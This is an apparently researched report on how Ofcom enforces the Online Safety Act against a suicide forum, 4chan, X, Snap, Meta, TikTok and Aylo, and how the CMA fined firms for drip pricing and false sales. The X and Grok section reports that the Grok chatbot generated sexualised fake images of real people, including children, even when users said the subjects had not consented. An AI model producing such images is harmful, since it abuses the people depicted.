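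The dispute has also reportedly reached diplomatic channels, and Katten describes it as a point of friction between the two governments. Unlike an unpaid fine, this friction could affect how Ofcom treats American companies that do have UK assets.

### The suicide forum

On 9 April 2025, Ofcom opened its first investigation under the Act, into an online suicide discussion forum run by a US provider. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, links the forum to more than 130 deaths in the UK, and several coroners have cited the forum in their reports. Intentionally encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime in the UK. Ofcom found illegal material on the forum throughout its investigation, and the provider had pinned or reposted some of it.

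On 1 July 2025 the forum blocked visitors with UK internet addresses. At first its landing page told them how to get round the block, but the forum removed the instructions after Ofcom objected. Ofcom then monitored the block and said it might give the case less priority, depending on what it found.

On 4 November the charity Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence that people in the UK could still reach the forum despite the block. They could use a "mirror site", a copy of the forum at a different web address, which was open to UK visitors until at least 6 November. The provider had blocked two addresses, and this was a third (Antoniou, 2026, *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement with GBP 950 000 suicide forum*). The mirror site later went offline, but registered users in the UK could still log in to the forum without a virtual private network (VPN), a tool that hides where a user is.

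Because some UK users could still access the forum, it still had links with the UK and owed duties under the Act. On 13 May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000, payable by 12 June. It also ordered the provider to assess its risks properly, moderate content and set up a complaints system by 28 May. Ofcom was preparing to ask a court for business disruption measures if the provider didn't comply.

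The forum then closed the login route, which removed the legal basis for an order. On 20 July, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had exhausted "all possible legal routes" under the Act. The forum hadn't paid its fine. A very small number of registered users could still get in for technical reasons that Ofcom didn't think the provider had caused. Ofcom couldn't identify any further change that would block more UK users without affecting people elsewhere.

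Ofcom had also considered a conditional order, which would have taken effect automatically if the forum lifted its block, but the Act doesn't provide for one. Ofcom and the UK courts can't use business disruption measures to shut a website down worldwide. Criminal proceedings were not available either because, as Antoniou points out, a fine under the Act rules out a prosecution for the same breaches.

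*UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that campaigners condemned the outcome. Ofcom responded that its investigation had led the forum to block the vast majority of UK users, and that major search engines had removed links to it. Ofcom had also written to internet providers to confirm that they can include suicide material in their content filters under its net neutrality guidance, which covers when they may treat some internet traffic differently.

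A court order requiring internet providers to block the forum would not have kept everyone out either, since people can get round such a block with a VPN. More importantly, the forum can lift its own block whenever it likes, which it couldn't do with one imposed under a court order. Ofcom would then have to establish a new breach before it could go to court.

### Why a working geoblock ends the case

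The Act regulates services only as they operate in the UK or affect UK users. A service that succeeds in blocking UK users therefore stops breaching its duties, whatever it shows to everyone else. To get business disruption measures, Ofcom has to show that a breach is continuing, even if the risk of harm is serious. It could still fine the provider for past breaches, as it did with Itai Tech, but a provider that has no UK assets and no longer wants UK visitors has little reason to pay.

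Ofcom accepts geoblocking as a legitimate choice. It asks the service to keep the block in place consistently and not to encourage people to get round it. It also considers the block when deciding whether further enforcement would make people in the UK safer. After Kiwi Farms blocked UK users, Ofcom suspended its inquiry and took no formal action. It then argued in the lawsuit that Kiwi Farms had no standing to sue because Ofcom wasn't pursuing the site.

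For a service with few UK users, a geoblock is likely to be much cheaper than age checks, moderation and risk assessments. It also cuts off people in the UK who used the service lawfully. That loss is small for a suicide forum but would be larger for a general-purpose service, such as an AI model.

4chan, by contrast, hasn't blocked the UK. If it is still in breach, the rule that protected the suicide forum doesn't protect 4chan. Ofcom could then ask a court to make internet providers block the site, but it would have to satisfy the court that a block was appropriate given the risk of harm. Byrne thinks Ofcom may try this and says 4chan has "already priced that in".

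Ofcom does not appear to have applied for business disruption measures against 4chan or anyone else. As far as is known, it has come closest with the suicide forum. So nobody yet knows how long a court would take, how much evidence it would require, or whether losing payment services and advertising would make a defiant company comply.

### Ofcom's proposals for stronger orders

In the October letter, Griffiths offered the Lords committee five ideas for changing this part of the Act. Two would close the gaps that the suicide forum exposed. Parliament could drop the requirement for a continuing breach, so that Ofcom could seek a pre-emptive order against a service that had geoblocked the UK or gone offline but could easily return. Parliament could also make clear that a court may grant a "dynamic" order, which Ofcom could extend to mirror sites without going back to court each time. With both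 changes, Ofcom could have asked for an order in July 2026 that covered the forum and any later copies of it.

A third idea is to let Ofcom seek an order solely because a company hasn't paid its fine. This would put pressure on companies that comply and still want UK visitors. AVS, Kick, Youngtek and Xgroovy seem to be in this position, and their fixed fines total £3.21 million, nearly half of all the fixed fines Ofcom had imposed by October. It would do much less against a provider that has already left and has no UK business to lose. It may also be disproportionate, because the court would be trying to collect a debt by cutting adults off from a site that now obeys the law.

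The fourth change would let Ofcom get interim orders faster. Ofcom can already ask for one before it finishes an investigation, but it has to show that the provider is likely to be in breach and that the harm is too serious to wait. Griffiths says that in practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order. Ofcom would like to have to show only that it has grounds to suspect a breach, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm to the public interest.

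Even then a court would have to approve the order, which takes time. Griffiths therefore suggested giving Ofcom itself a new power to require interim action from a provider in urgent cases. This could help with a company that generally cooperates with Ofcom, but it would add little against a provider like 4chan, which already ignores Ofcom's orders.

Free expression is a good reason to keep the bar for blocking orders high. An order blocks the whole site, including lawful posts. Requiring proof of a continuing breach lets a court check the evidence first. An interim order based on suspicion could cut people off from a site that later turned out to be complying. A pre-emptive order would go further, because it would apply to a service that had stopped breaking UK law, possibly over material that is legal where the service operates.

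Byrne makes a stronger version of this argument, calling interim blocking "more or less unilateral censorship" that Parliament has already rejected. That description fits Ofcom's proposals poorly, because four of the five would keep the decision with a court, and the fifth concerns instructions to the provider rather than blocking by third parties. Byrne's better objection is practical. Anyone determined to reach a blocked site can use a VPN, so a block most reliably stops casual visitors. For a suicide forum, those may include people in a crisis who come across it by chance, which seems a good reason to block it. The case for blocking is weaker for a general message board where most visitors are adults looking for lawful discussion.

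A sensible compromise might be to allow pre-emptive orders only where the harm is grave, the service has a record of unreliable geoblocks, and Ofcom has made a final decision that the service broke the law. The suicide forum would meet all three conditions, but a site that blocked the UK promptly and kept the block in place would not.

The government agrees there is a problem but has not yet chosen a remedy. Ofcom said in July that it was working with ministers on how to strengthen the orders while keeping "robust safeguards" for freedom of expression, and that any change was for government and Parliament to decide. On 30 September the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, said there was "really a problem" with Ofcom's ability to enforce the online safety rules and signalled further regulation, according to *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules* (Koopman, 2026).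 Griffiths sent the five proposals to the Lords committee the following week.

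## How has Ofcom dealt with the largest platforms?

As of early December 2026, Ofcom does not appear to have fined any of the largest platforms under the Online Safety Act. It fined Meta £450,000 in November, but under the Communications Act 2003, for inaccurate answers to questions about WhatsApp's business messaging (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026)). It has relied mainly on pressing large companies in private and getting public promises from them. During 2026 it also opened Online Safety Act investigations into X, TikTok, Pornhub's owner Aylo and Meta.

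### X and Grok

In early January 2026, people were using the Grok chatbot's account on the social network X to create and share sexualised fake images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January to ask how the images had spread on such a scale. It opened an investigation on 12 January and sent X the first information notices in the case the following week.

X soon said it had taken measures to address the problem, but they don't seem to have fully worked. Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Other regulators had also begun investigating by then. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's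 Office, opened one on 3 February into whether X and Grok's developer, xAI, had used personal data lawfully.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) initially covered X's risk assessments, its protection of users from illegal content and of children from harmful content, and its reporting and complaints systems. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had properly assessed the risk of these images spreading, tried to prevent it, and quickly taken down the ones it knew about.

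On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, including how X handles reports and complaints about it. While examining X's evidence, Ofcom had found that accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults, though only under specific conditions. The problem had no direct connection with Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom dropped the duties to protect children from the case so that it could move faster on the rest. It made no finding on whether X had breached those duties and said it might come back to them.

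Youngtek also fixed its age checks soon after Ofcom opened a case, but Ofcom still fined it £500,000. Youngtek's breach was more serious, because it had no effective checks at all, while X's checks had a flaw. Even so, a small pornography company might reasonably ask why a prompt fix ended this part of X's case but didn't spare Youngtek a fine.

Ofcom had promised another update on X before the end of the year. On 2 December, nearly 11 months after the investigation began, its case page showed no provisional decision. Ofcom had warned in February that such cases typically take months and that it needed a fair process for its decisions to "stick". It also played down blocking X in the UK, saying it was unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

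### Why Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok

Grok is also available as a separate service outside X. People could make the same kinds of images there, but Ofcom had no power to investigate their creation.

This is because the Act covers only some chatbots. According to Ofcom, a chatbot falls outside it completely if:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
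- it does not search several websites or databases to answer them
- it cannot generate pornography

Even when a chatbot fails one of these tests and is covered by the Act, much of what it produces may not be. An image that a chatbot creates without searching the internet generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service. X's duties on illegal content apply when someone posts a Grok image on X, because other users can see it, but those duties don't apply to xAI when someone makes the same image in a private conversation with the standalone Grok. Even the X investigation is therefore about how X handled the images, and only indirectly about the AI model that made them.

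The Act's age-check duty for pornography can apply to a chatbot that generates it. In February, Ofcom was still questioning xAI and considering whether to investigate it under this duty. It had opened a similar investigation on 15 January into Novi, whose AI companion chatbot has between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users (Ofcom (2026)).

But age checks don't solve the main problem with Grok. They can stop a child from using a chatbot to make pornography, but they don't protect a woman whose colleague passes the check and uses it to make a fake nude of her. Itai Tech's "nudification" site raised the same problem, but Ofcom fined the company for lacking age checks, not for the images its tools made.

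The criminal law covers some of this. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already an offence, including when AI had made the image. On 6 February 2026 it also became an offence to create such an image or ask someone to create one. This lets prosecutors charge the person who types the request, but it doesn't give Ofcom power over the chatbot's design.

The government had started to look at the gap before the Grok images spread. In December 2025 the technology secretary told a committee of MPs that the government would consider how to regulate chatbots. In February Ofcom said it was supporting that work, and that any change to its powers was for the government and Parliament to decide.

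### Snap's risk assessment

Ofcom's less formal work with large companies starts with their risk assessments. In 2025 it reviewed 104 assessments from large and small services and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns. All 11 sent a revised assessment or more information.

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, was the only one of the 11 that Ofcom put through a formal process called compliance remediation. Ofcom thought Snapchat's assessment understated how likely illegal content and activity were on the app. Snap revised it, but Ofcom was still not satisfied and told the company it was considering enforcement action. Snap then agreed to reassess the risk level it had given to every type of harm. Instead of opening an investigation, Ofcom gave it one last chance to do this. In January 2026, Ofcom announced that the new assessment was materially better.

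Risk ratings matter because a company must reduce the risks that its own latest assessment identifies, and Ofcom's codes of practice recommend more safety measures for riskier services. A company that rates its risks too low can therefore avoid some of the cost of safety measures. When Snap raised its ratings, it took on wider legal duties, which Ofcom can enforce.

### X's commitments on hate and terror content

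In December 2025 Ofcom began checking how the largest social media companies deal with illegal hate and terror content after users report it. Several campaign groups sent it evidence that such content was staying up. The issue had become more urgent after a series of attacks on British Jews, including one at a Manchester synagogue that October.

X made three public commitments, which Ofcom (2026) accepted on 15 May. It agreed to review suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours of a report on average, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours. It also agreed to talk to experts about its reporting system, because some organisations couldn't tell whether X had received or acted on their reports. Finally, if X found that a banned terrorist organisation was running an account reported for illegal terrorist content, it would block access to that account in the UK.

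These commitments, like Ofcom's other informal ones, are not legally binding. X must send Ofcom performance figures every quarter for a year, but Ofcom can't fine X simply for missing a target.

X could also meet both targets while taking more than four days to review about one report in seven. If it took 10 hours each to review 85% of reports and 100 hours each for the rest, the average would be 23.5 hours. The targets cover only reports made through X's dedicated UK tool for illegal content.

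More importantly, the targets measure how quickly X reviews a post, not whether it makes the right decision. Iman Atta of Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim hate, welcomed the commitments in May but said the test was "not what is promised, but what is delivered". As of the first quarterly report, in October, X had met its targets, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively it took down illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

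Ofcom needs a way to check the decisions themselves. In May it said it would do its own large-scale analysis of how quickly and effectively X and other platforms deal with this content. This analysis should be better evidence than X's review times.

### Promises to protect children

In March 2026 Ofcom publicly demanded that Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snap, TikTok and YouTube protect children better. Ofcom (2026) published their answers on 21 May. Snap, Meta and the gaming platform Roblox agreed to new measures against grooming, where an adult builds a relationship with a child to abuse them.

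Snap promised the most, agreeing to adopt all the anti-grooming measures that Ofcom's codes recommend and to introduce effective age checks for all UK users over the summer. Meta promised less, and Ofcom was still pressing it to stop recommending children's accounts as new connections.

The table sets out the main changes that X, Snap, Meta and Roblox agreed to make.

| Company | Main changes | Legally binding? | How Ofcom checks |
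|---|---|---|---|
| X | Review reports of hate and terror content faster; withhold UK access to banned groups' accounts | No | Quarterly figures from X for a year, plus Ofcom's own analysis |
| Snap (January) | Reassess the risk of every type of illegal content | Yes, in effect: Snap must reduce the risks it identifies | Reviews the safety measures that Snap adopts |
| Snap (May) | Stop adult strangers contacting children by default; stop prompting children to add people they don't know | No, but Snap has a binding duty to reduce the risk of grooming | Deadlines and monitoring |
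| Meta | Hide teenagers' connection lists on Instagram by default; use AI to detect sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers | No, but the same duty applies | Deadlines and monitoring |
| Roblox | Let parents turn off direct chat for under-16s | No, but the same duty applies | Deadlines and monitoring |

Ofcom made less progress on the feeds that recommend content to children. Meta promised to bring some of Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook. TikTok and YouTube made no significant commitments and said their feeds were already safe for children. Ofcom disagreed, based on its own research. Among children aged 11 to 17 who had seen harmful content, 53% remembered coming across it on TikTok and 36% on YouTube.

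Ofcom had already sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube information notices about how they keep harmful content away from children. To check their answers independently, it was considering expert audits and remote inspections, in which it would watch a company's moderation, algorithms and age checks as they ran.

Five of the six services also agreed to notify Ofcom whenever they updated a risk assessment before making a significant change, while TikTok said it would do so "where required". The commitment goes beyond what the Act requires. It gives Ofcom a chance to examine a feature before children use it, but not the power to stop a launch.

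### TikTok and Aylo

On 16 July 2026, eight weeks after publishing TikTok's answer, Ofcom opened an investigation into the company. *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) concerns whether TikTok's systems adequately protect children from harmful content and whether its age checks are good enough. TikTok uses age inference, which estimates whether someone is a child from information such as how they use the app. Ofcom's research suggested that such models may in some cases have missed a significant proportion of children.

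The age-check part of the case may be legally harder than the pornography cases. A platform doesn't have to use highly effective age checks for the most harmful types of content if its terms ban that content for all users. TikTok could rely on this exception for any such content it bans. It would still need proportionate systems to keep the content away from children, but Ofcom would have to examine those systems to show that they were inadequate. Ofcom expected to spend at least three months just gathering and analysing evidence.

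The Aylo investigation, which Ofcom opened in September, is also about whether an age check works. Aylo had blocked most new UK visitors from Pornhub in February 2026. In May it let some back in if they had verified their age through Apple's system for iPhones and iPads. Ofcom said at the time that the site, not the device maker, was responsible for keeping children out (Figueiredo, 2026, *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks*).

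Sugg (2026) explains in *Ofcom launches investigation into Pornhub owner Aylo over age verification concerns* that Ofcom is concerned Aylo may not have done enough due diligence and testing before it started relying on Apple's checks. Ofcom isn't examining how Apple runs those checks, but it is also examining whether Aylo properly assessed children's access to the site before changing its system.

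AVS and Kick had no age checks when Ofcom opened their cases, but Aylo has one, supplied by one of the world's largest technology companies. If Ofcom finds a breach, other companies will know they must test a supplier's safety system themselves, however reputable the supplier.

### Meta and Instagram Instants

Ofcom opened its first Online Safety Act investigation into Meta on 6 October 2026 (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). Ofcom is examining whether Meta properly assessed the risks of Instants, a feature for sharing disappearing photos, before adding it to Instagram in May.

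When a user takes a photo in Instagram's Instants feature, the app sends it immediately, but the user can tap a button to undo this. Friends see the photo alongside their direct messages and can open it only once. The sender keeps a copy in a private archive and can repost it later in a "recap". Many users did not realise that photos were sent immediately and shared pictures they had taken only to try the feature, according to The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026).

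The Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment before a significant change to a service. Ofcom is examining whether Meta's assessment met this standard for the risks of illegal content and harm to children. Ofcom's director of enforcement, George Lusty, said that companies had to build safety into a product from the start.

Meta says it did assess the risks and briefed Ofcom several times before the launch, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*. It also points to design safeguards. Instants has no public feed and blocks screenshots, forwarding and resharing. Meta says it will co-operate with the investigation.

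So Ofcom and Meta will probably argue mainly about whether Meta's assessment was good enough, not whether Meta did one. Ofcom has to show that Instants was a significant change and that the assessment missed or underrated risks Meta should have considered. It doesn't have to prove that Instants harmed a child, because launching a significant change without an adequate assessment is itself a breach.

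The accidental photos could help Ofcom here. A feature that sends a picture before the user expects it carries an obvious risk for teenagers, so a good assessment would presumably have discussed it. But Ofcom would have to avoid judging the assessment with hindsight. If Meta had considered accidental sharing and reasonably concluded that the undo button was enough, some users missing the button wouldn't prove a breach.

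A suitable assessment would also have to weigh the protection the design safeguards offer against their limits and possible harms. Blocking screenshots makes it harder to pass on an intimate photo, although a recipient can still photograph the screen with another phone. Disappearing photos could make abuse harder to prove, since a child who received one might have nothing left to show a parent or the police.

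Meta's briefings are awkward for Ofcom too, because if it knew about Instants before May, it is unclear why it waited until October to open a case. One possible explanation is that a briefing describes a product, while a risk assessment contains the company's reasoning about its risks. Companies have to complete these assessments but don't have to send them to Ofcom unless it formally asks. So Ofcom might have heard about the feature without seeing whether Meta had analysed it properly. In the same month as the launch, Meta promised to tell Ofcom about updated risk assessments before making significant changes, which should make this less likely.

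Ofcom could not have refused permission for the launch, because the Act doesn't require companies to get permission. A company decides whether its assessment is adequate, and Ofcom can challenge that decision later. This is the closest case so far to a dispute over whether a developer properly tested an AI model before releasing it.

Meta is already challenging in court the way Ofcom calculates fees and maximum penalties, and has reportedly appealed against Ofcom's decision to put Instagram and WhatsApp in the category of services with the heaviest duties. If Meta won on penalties, the maximum fine in the Instants case could fall. Ofcom therefore has good reason to expect Meta to challenge any decision that goes against the company, and to build the case carefully.

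### Whether engagement works better than investigation

In August 2026 Ofcom explained why it doesn't open more investigations into large platforms. It compared investigations to criminal court cases, which take time, and said another approach could often prevent or remedy harm more quickly. It also accepted that informal work depends on companies being willing to engage and keep their promises.

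The Molly Rose Foundation (2025) had criticised this approach in a letter to Ofcom the previous September. By then Ofcom had launched more than 40 investigations, but with large firms it had relied on what the charity called its "supervisory relationship". The charity thought Meta still treated compliance as a box-ticking exercise, and asked Ofcom to investigate Meta's risk assessments. It argued that a suitable assessment would have identified the risks Meta was "rushing to close". When LBC put online safety concerns to Meta, the company pointed to its Teen Accounts, which make teenagers' Instagram profiles private by default. Ofcom opened its first Online Safety Act case against Meta 13 months after the letter, over a feature that hadn't existed when the charity wrote it.

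Ofcom can reasonably argue that pressing a company to make changes is faster than investigating it. It got Snap to redo its risk assessment within the first year of the duties, while its investigation of X had produced no provisional decision after almost 11 months. A rushed case against a large company could also fail on appeal, which would weaken Ofcom's position with all the others.

But the evidence that engagement makes children safer is weak. In May 2026 Ofcom reported that children's overall exposure to harmful content had changed little since platforms' child safety duties began in July 2025. It found that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had come across some in a four-week period. This suggests that almost a year of supervision, together with the new duties, had made little difference to what children saw. It doesn't show that the promises companies made in May failed, because they had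 not yet carried them out.

Engagement and investigation are also less distinct than either side suggests. Snap's first revision, made before Ofcom mentioned enforcement, wasn't good enough, but its second was much better and came after Ofcom threatened formal action. X fixed its age restrictions during an investigation, before any decision. Both companies changed quickly when a formal penalty was a real possibility.

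That threat will probably weaken if Ofcom never carries it out. A large platform can currently expect to avoid a fine if it responds late but constructively. It can also expect to avoid a finding that it broke the law, which would count against it if Ofcom fined it later. This gives it some reason to wait for Ofcom to complain before spending money on safety.

Ofcom could reduce this problem without investigating every company. Snap's case is a better model than X's commitments on hate and terror content, because Ofcom gave Snap a clear final chance and the process ended with an assessment that increased Snap's legal duties. Ofcom could use the same process more often and investigate any company that fails it.

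Outsiders would still find it hard to judge the results because the law limits what Ofcom can disclose. Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, has announced a review of its online safety work, including how Ofcom could be more transparent. For Snap, the most useful figure would be the number of children contacted by adult strangers on the app before and after the changes.

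## How has the CMA used its power to fine for breaches of consumer law?

By 18 November 2026 the CMA had opened consumer cases against 23 businesses. These cases had led to more than £12 million in fines and £2.3 million in refunds, according to EconoTimes' *UK Watchdog Opens Pricing Investigations Into Gym and Travel Firms* (2026). Nearly all of that money came from six settlements in which the company admitted breaking the law.

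The CMA's published totals cover overlapping periods, so they are easy to add up wrongly. The CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) covers April 2025 to April 2026. In that first year the CMA opened 14 investigations, sent 157 advisory and warning letters and 46 information notices, imposed £4.7 million in fines and ordered £760,000 in refunds. On 14 October Cochrane (2026), its executive director for consumer protection, gave figures "since April 2026" in *Direct consumer enforcement*: six more investigations, bringing the total to 20, over £11.8 million in fines and over £2.3 million in redress.

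The CMA's fines totalled about £12.3 million by 14 October, which fits the November figure. The two sets of fines add up to £16.5 million, but both include the £4.2 million fine on the AA that the CMA announced on 15 April 2026. The refunds overlap in the same way, so the total for both periods is £2.3 million. Apart from the AA fine, the first year's fines came to £0.5 million, most of which was a fine on Euro Car Parks for not answering an information notice.

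The CMA sent 157 letters in the first year, 154 of them in two rounds. One round went to 100 businesses in 14 sectors about extra fees and sales tactics, and the other to 54 firms that publish customer reviews. The CMA says 90% of the review firms then acted to improve their policies, though that figure doesn't measure how many fake reviews disappeared. In March 2026 it opened investigations into five companies, including Autotrader and Just Eat, over reviews, and all five were still open in October.

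A business that ignores a letter risks investigation. The law firm Travers Smith notes in *B2C businesses* (2026) that the CMA's latest drip-pricing investigations involved firms that had already received one.

### The eight online pricing cases

The CMA opened its first eight cases under the new powers in November 2025, after reviewing online pricing across the economy. Five were about drip pricing, in which a business shows customers a price and adds compulsory charges later. The CMA began investigating Marks Electrical and Appliances Direct for pre-selected extras, which are optional paid services that a website adds to the basket unless the customer removes them. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, adds that the CMA was also checking whether time-limited sales at Wayfair and Appliances Direct ended when the retailers said they would.

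The CMA has settled seven of the eight. The AA owns BSM, so one decision and one fine cover both driving schools.

| Business | Conduct | Fine | Refunds | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA Driving School and BSM | £3 booking fee left out of the initial price | £4,200,000 | Over £760,000 | 15 Apr 2026 |
| Marks Electrical | Pre-selected extras | £720,000 | About £600,000 | 18 June 2026 |
| StubHub UK | Delivery and service fees added at checkout | £889,200 | Over £590,000 | 23 June 2026 |
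| Gold's Gym | Joining fee left out of the initial price | £45,000 | Over £440,000 across the three October cases | 14 Oct 2026 |
| Wayfair | False time-limited sale | £4,800,000 | Included above | 14 Oct 2026 |
| Appliances Direct | False time-limited discounts | £1,200,000 | Included above | 14 Oct 2026 |
| viagogo | Taxes and booking fees added during checkout (provisional finding) | None yet | None yet | 19 Nov 2026 |
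| **Total** | | **£11,854,200** | **Over £2.3 million** | |

Wayfair advertised products in a "24-hour flash sale" and then kept selling some of them at the same price or less, according to Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026). Appliances Direct used banners to describe its deals as limited, but the same discount codes kept reappearing over many days. Marks Electrical's extras included recycling the customer's old appliance, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pre-ticked and penalised* (2026).

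The CMA has since continued its work on pricing. On 2 November 2026 it sent retailers an open letter, *Online retailers* (2026), reminding them that the total price should include compulsory delivery fees. Two weeks later it opened drip-pricing investigations into the gym chain Bannatyne and two holiday firms, Secret Escapes and Caledonian Travel.

### What a company agrees to when it settles

The AA's case took just under five months. The CMA opened it on 17 November 2025 and sent an information notice the same day. The AA immediately changed its websites to show new customers the booking fee earlier, but still left it out of the total price until checkout. It corrected that on 4 December and the page for existing customers on 15 December. The CMA issued its provisional decision on 6 March 2026, the AA agreed to settle on 1 April, and the final decision followed two weeks later.

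The CMA's *Final Infringement Notice* (2026) sets out the terms. Besides the usual admission and waiver of appeal, the AA had to refund the fees, pay the fine and accept a shorter procedure. In return, the CMA cut the fine by 40%, from £7 million to £4.2 million. If the AA missed the 15 June payment date or broke another condition, the CMA could withdraw the discount and demand the full amount.

The AA formally agreed to settle after the provisional decision, when the discount is normally at most 25%. It probably got the full 40% because settlement talks had already started, and the CMA can issue a provisional decision as part of such talks.

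Customers did not have to claim their refunds. The AA had details of everyone who had paid the fee, so it could return the money to their cards or send a cheque. The CMA estimated the average refund at around £9. Customers had paid about £800,000 in booking fees, slightly more than the AA had to return, presumably because it had already refunded some customers.

Marks Electrical's settlement cost it more relative to its size. The CMA cut the fine by 40%, from £1.2 million to £720,000. The retailer also had to refund about £600,000 to nearly 40,000 customers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Caught offside in the penalty box* (2026). The total was about £1.3 million. Marks Electrical held £4.4 million in cash at the end of March, according to its stock exchange announcement, *Conclusion of CMA Investigation*, so the settlement would use up about 30% of that.

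If Marks Electrical had fought the case and received the same fine without a discount, it would have paid about £1.8 million plus its legal costs. It had stopped pre-selecting the extras as soon as the CMA opened the investigation, so it gave up little by settling except the chance to win. It had six months from 15 June to pay the fine, so payment may not have been due by early December.

Settling has a disadvantage for the CMA too. None of the six companies can appeal, so no court has yet tested how the CMA interprets the new law or sets its fines.

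### How the CMA calculated the AA's fine

The CMA calculates a fine in five steps, starting with a percentage of the company's UK turnover and then adjusting the result. For the AA, it used the turnover of the whole group, £1.45 billion.

| Step | CMA's decision | Fine after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seriousness | 15% of UK turnover | £217.5 million |
| 2. Deterrence | No change | £217.5 million |
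| 3. Aggravating and mitigating factors | 5% off for extra co-operation | £206.6 million |
| 4. Proportionality and legal maximum | About 97% off | £7 million |
| 5. Settlement | 40% off | £4.2 million |

The 15% reflects how much harm the breach caused and how far the AA was to blame. The CMA rated the harm "moderate". The fee was small and the breach lasted less than a year, but it affected about 90,000 people, and most new customers saw the fee only after they had chosen their lessons and entered their details. The CMA rated the AA's culpability "high" because, two days before the new powers began, the CMA had published guidance explaining that drip pricing was illegal. These ratings gave a range of 15% to 22.5%, and the CMA chose the lowest figure.

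The first three steps made little difference to what the AA paid. They produced a figure of more than £200 million, well above the AA's legal maximum of about £145 million. The CMA decided this was disproportionate and reduced it to £7 million. It pointed out that driving lessons were a small part of the AA's business, that customers had paid only about £800,000 in fees, and that the AA was refunding them and had co-operated. But it didn't calculate the £7 million from these facts, and described this step as a matter of "evaluation and judgement".

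The law firm Macfarlanes, in *The price isn't right* (2026), writes that the decision "lays bare" the CMA's approach to penalties. The CMA does explain its reasons, and more fully than Ofcom usually does. But a company in a similar position still couldn't use the decision to predict its own fine, because nearly all of the reduction came from a judgement that followed no formula.

### Why the CMA could move quickly

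The rules on drip pricing are unusually clear. If a customer must pay a fee, and the business can reasonably calculate it in advance, the business must include it in the price from the start. The CMA did not have to prove that the AA intended to mislead anyone or that the £3 fee changed anyone's decision. It did have to show harm to consumers collectively, but the number of customers was enough to show this.

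The evidence was also on the companies' websites. CMA staff had recorded the AA's booking process on 4 September 2025, more than ten weeks before opening the case. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026), says the investigations came from the CMA using AI agents to go through large numbers of online purchases and look for possible breaches.

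The CMA could spot the breach by itself, but it relied on the AA for the figures behind the fine and the refunds. A website doesn't show how many customers paid a fee or how much they paid in total. The AA supplied this information in reply to two information notices and answered follow-up questions by email.

Clear rules and visible evidence do not always bring a quick result, as viagogo's case shows. Like StubHub, viagogo resells event tickets, and the CMA opened both cases at the same time over the same kind of conduct. StubHub stopped adding late fees by 7 December 2025, admitted the breach and settled in about seven months. viagogo had not sought settlement talks, and the CMA took a year to reach a provisional decision. According to the CMA (2026), it was the first of these cases to reach that stage without settlement talks.

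The provisional decision covers three websites run by two viagogo companies. On viagogo.co.uk, the suspected breach ended on 29 December 2025. On viagogo.com, it lasted until at least 29 July 2026, and on viagogo.com/ww it was still going on in November. viagogo can now inspect the CMA's evidence and put its case to three decision-makers, at least two of whom have not worked on the investigation. It could still persuade them that it did not break the law.

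Both ticket sites faced the same rules, so StubHub's willingness to settle probably explains much of the difference, although viagogo's case also involved more websites. Settling doesn't guarantee speed, though. Gold's Gym settled for the smallest fine of all, but its case took more than ten months from opening to final decision, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Gold's Gym (UK) Limited* (2025).

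Companies also have commercial reasons to settle. All six earn money from UK customers and presumably want to keep doing so, and Marks Electrical also had shareholders to reassure. These commercial interests matter more than where a company is based. StubHub UK's operator is Spanish and Wayfair is American, but both settled, while 4chan, a Delaware company, has ignored Ofcom's fines. None of the six companies has explained in detail why it settled, so the importance of reputation is an inference.

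The new powers saved time. The CMA had to take the mattress company Emma Sleep to court under its old powers, over misleading countdown timers and false discount claims. On 22 May 2026 the High Court confirmed that Emma Sleep had acted illegally, after the company admitted this and gave the CMA binding undertakings. The court still had to rule on the part of the case about "was/now" prices. Using its new powers, the CMA took 11 months to deal with a similar false sale by Wayfair and fine the company, without going to court.

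### Whether the targets were easy and the fines too low

FanFair Alliance, which campaigns against large-scale ticket touting, welcomed StubHub's fine but called drip pricing "only the tip of the iceberg". Its campaign manager, Adam Webb, said the group had repeatedly told the CMA about far more serious offences by ticket resale sites, according to Access All Areas' *StubHub UK fined by CMA over ticket pricing breach*.

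The CMA answers that drip pricing is common and expensive. It cites 2023 government research, which found that 46% of online businesses used at least one dripped fee and that these fees cost consumers between £595 million and £3.5 billion a year. That is a good reason to start with drip pricing, even if the cases were relatively easy to prove. The CMA has since taken on companies that may be harder to beat, including Ryanair, Adobe and Microsoft, but it had not announced findings against any of them by mid-November. These cases will show more about how it handles a difficult dispute.

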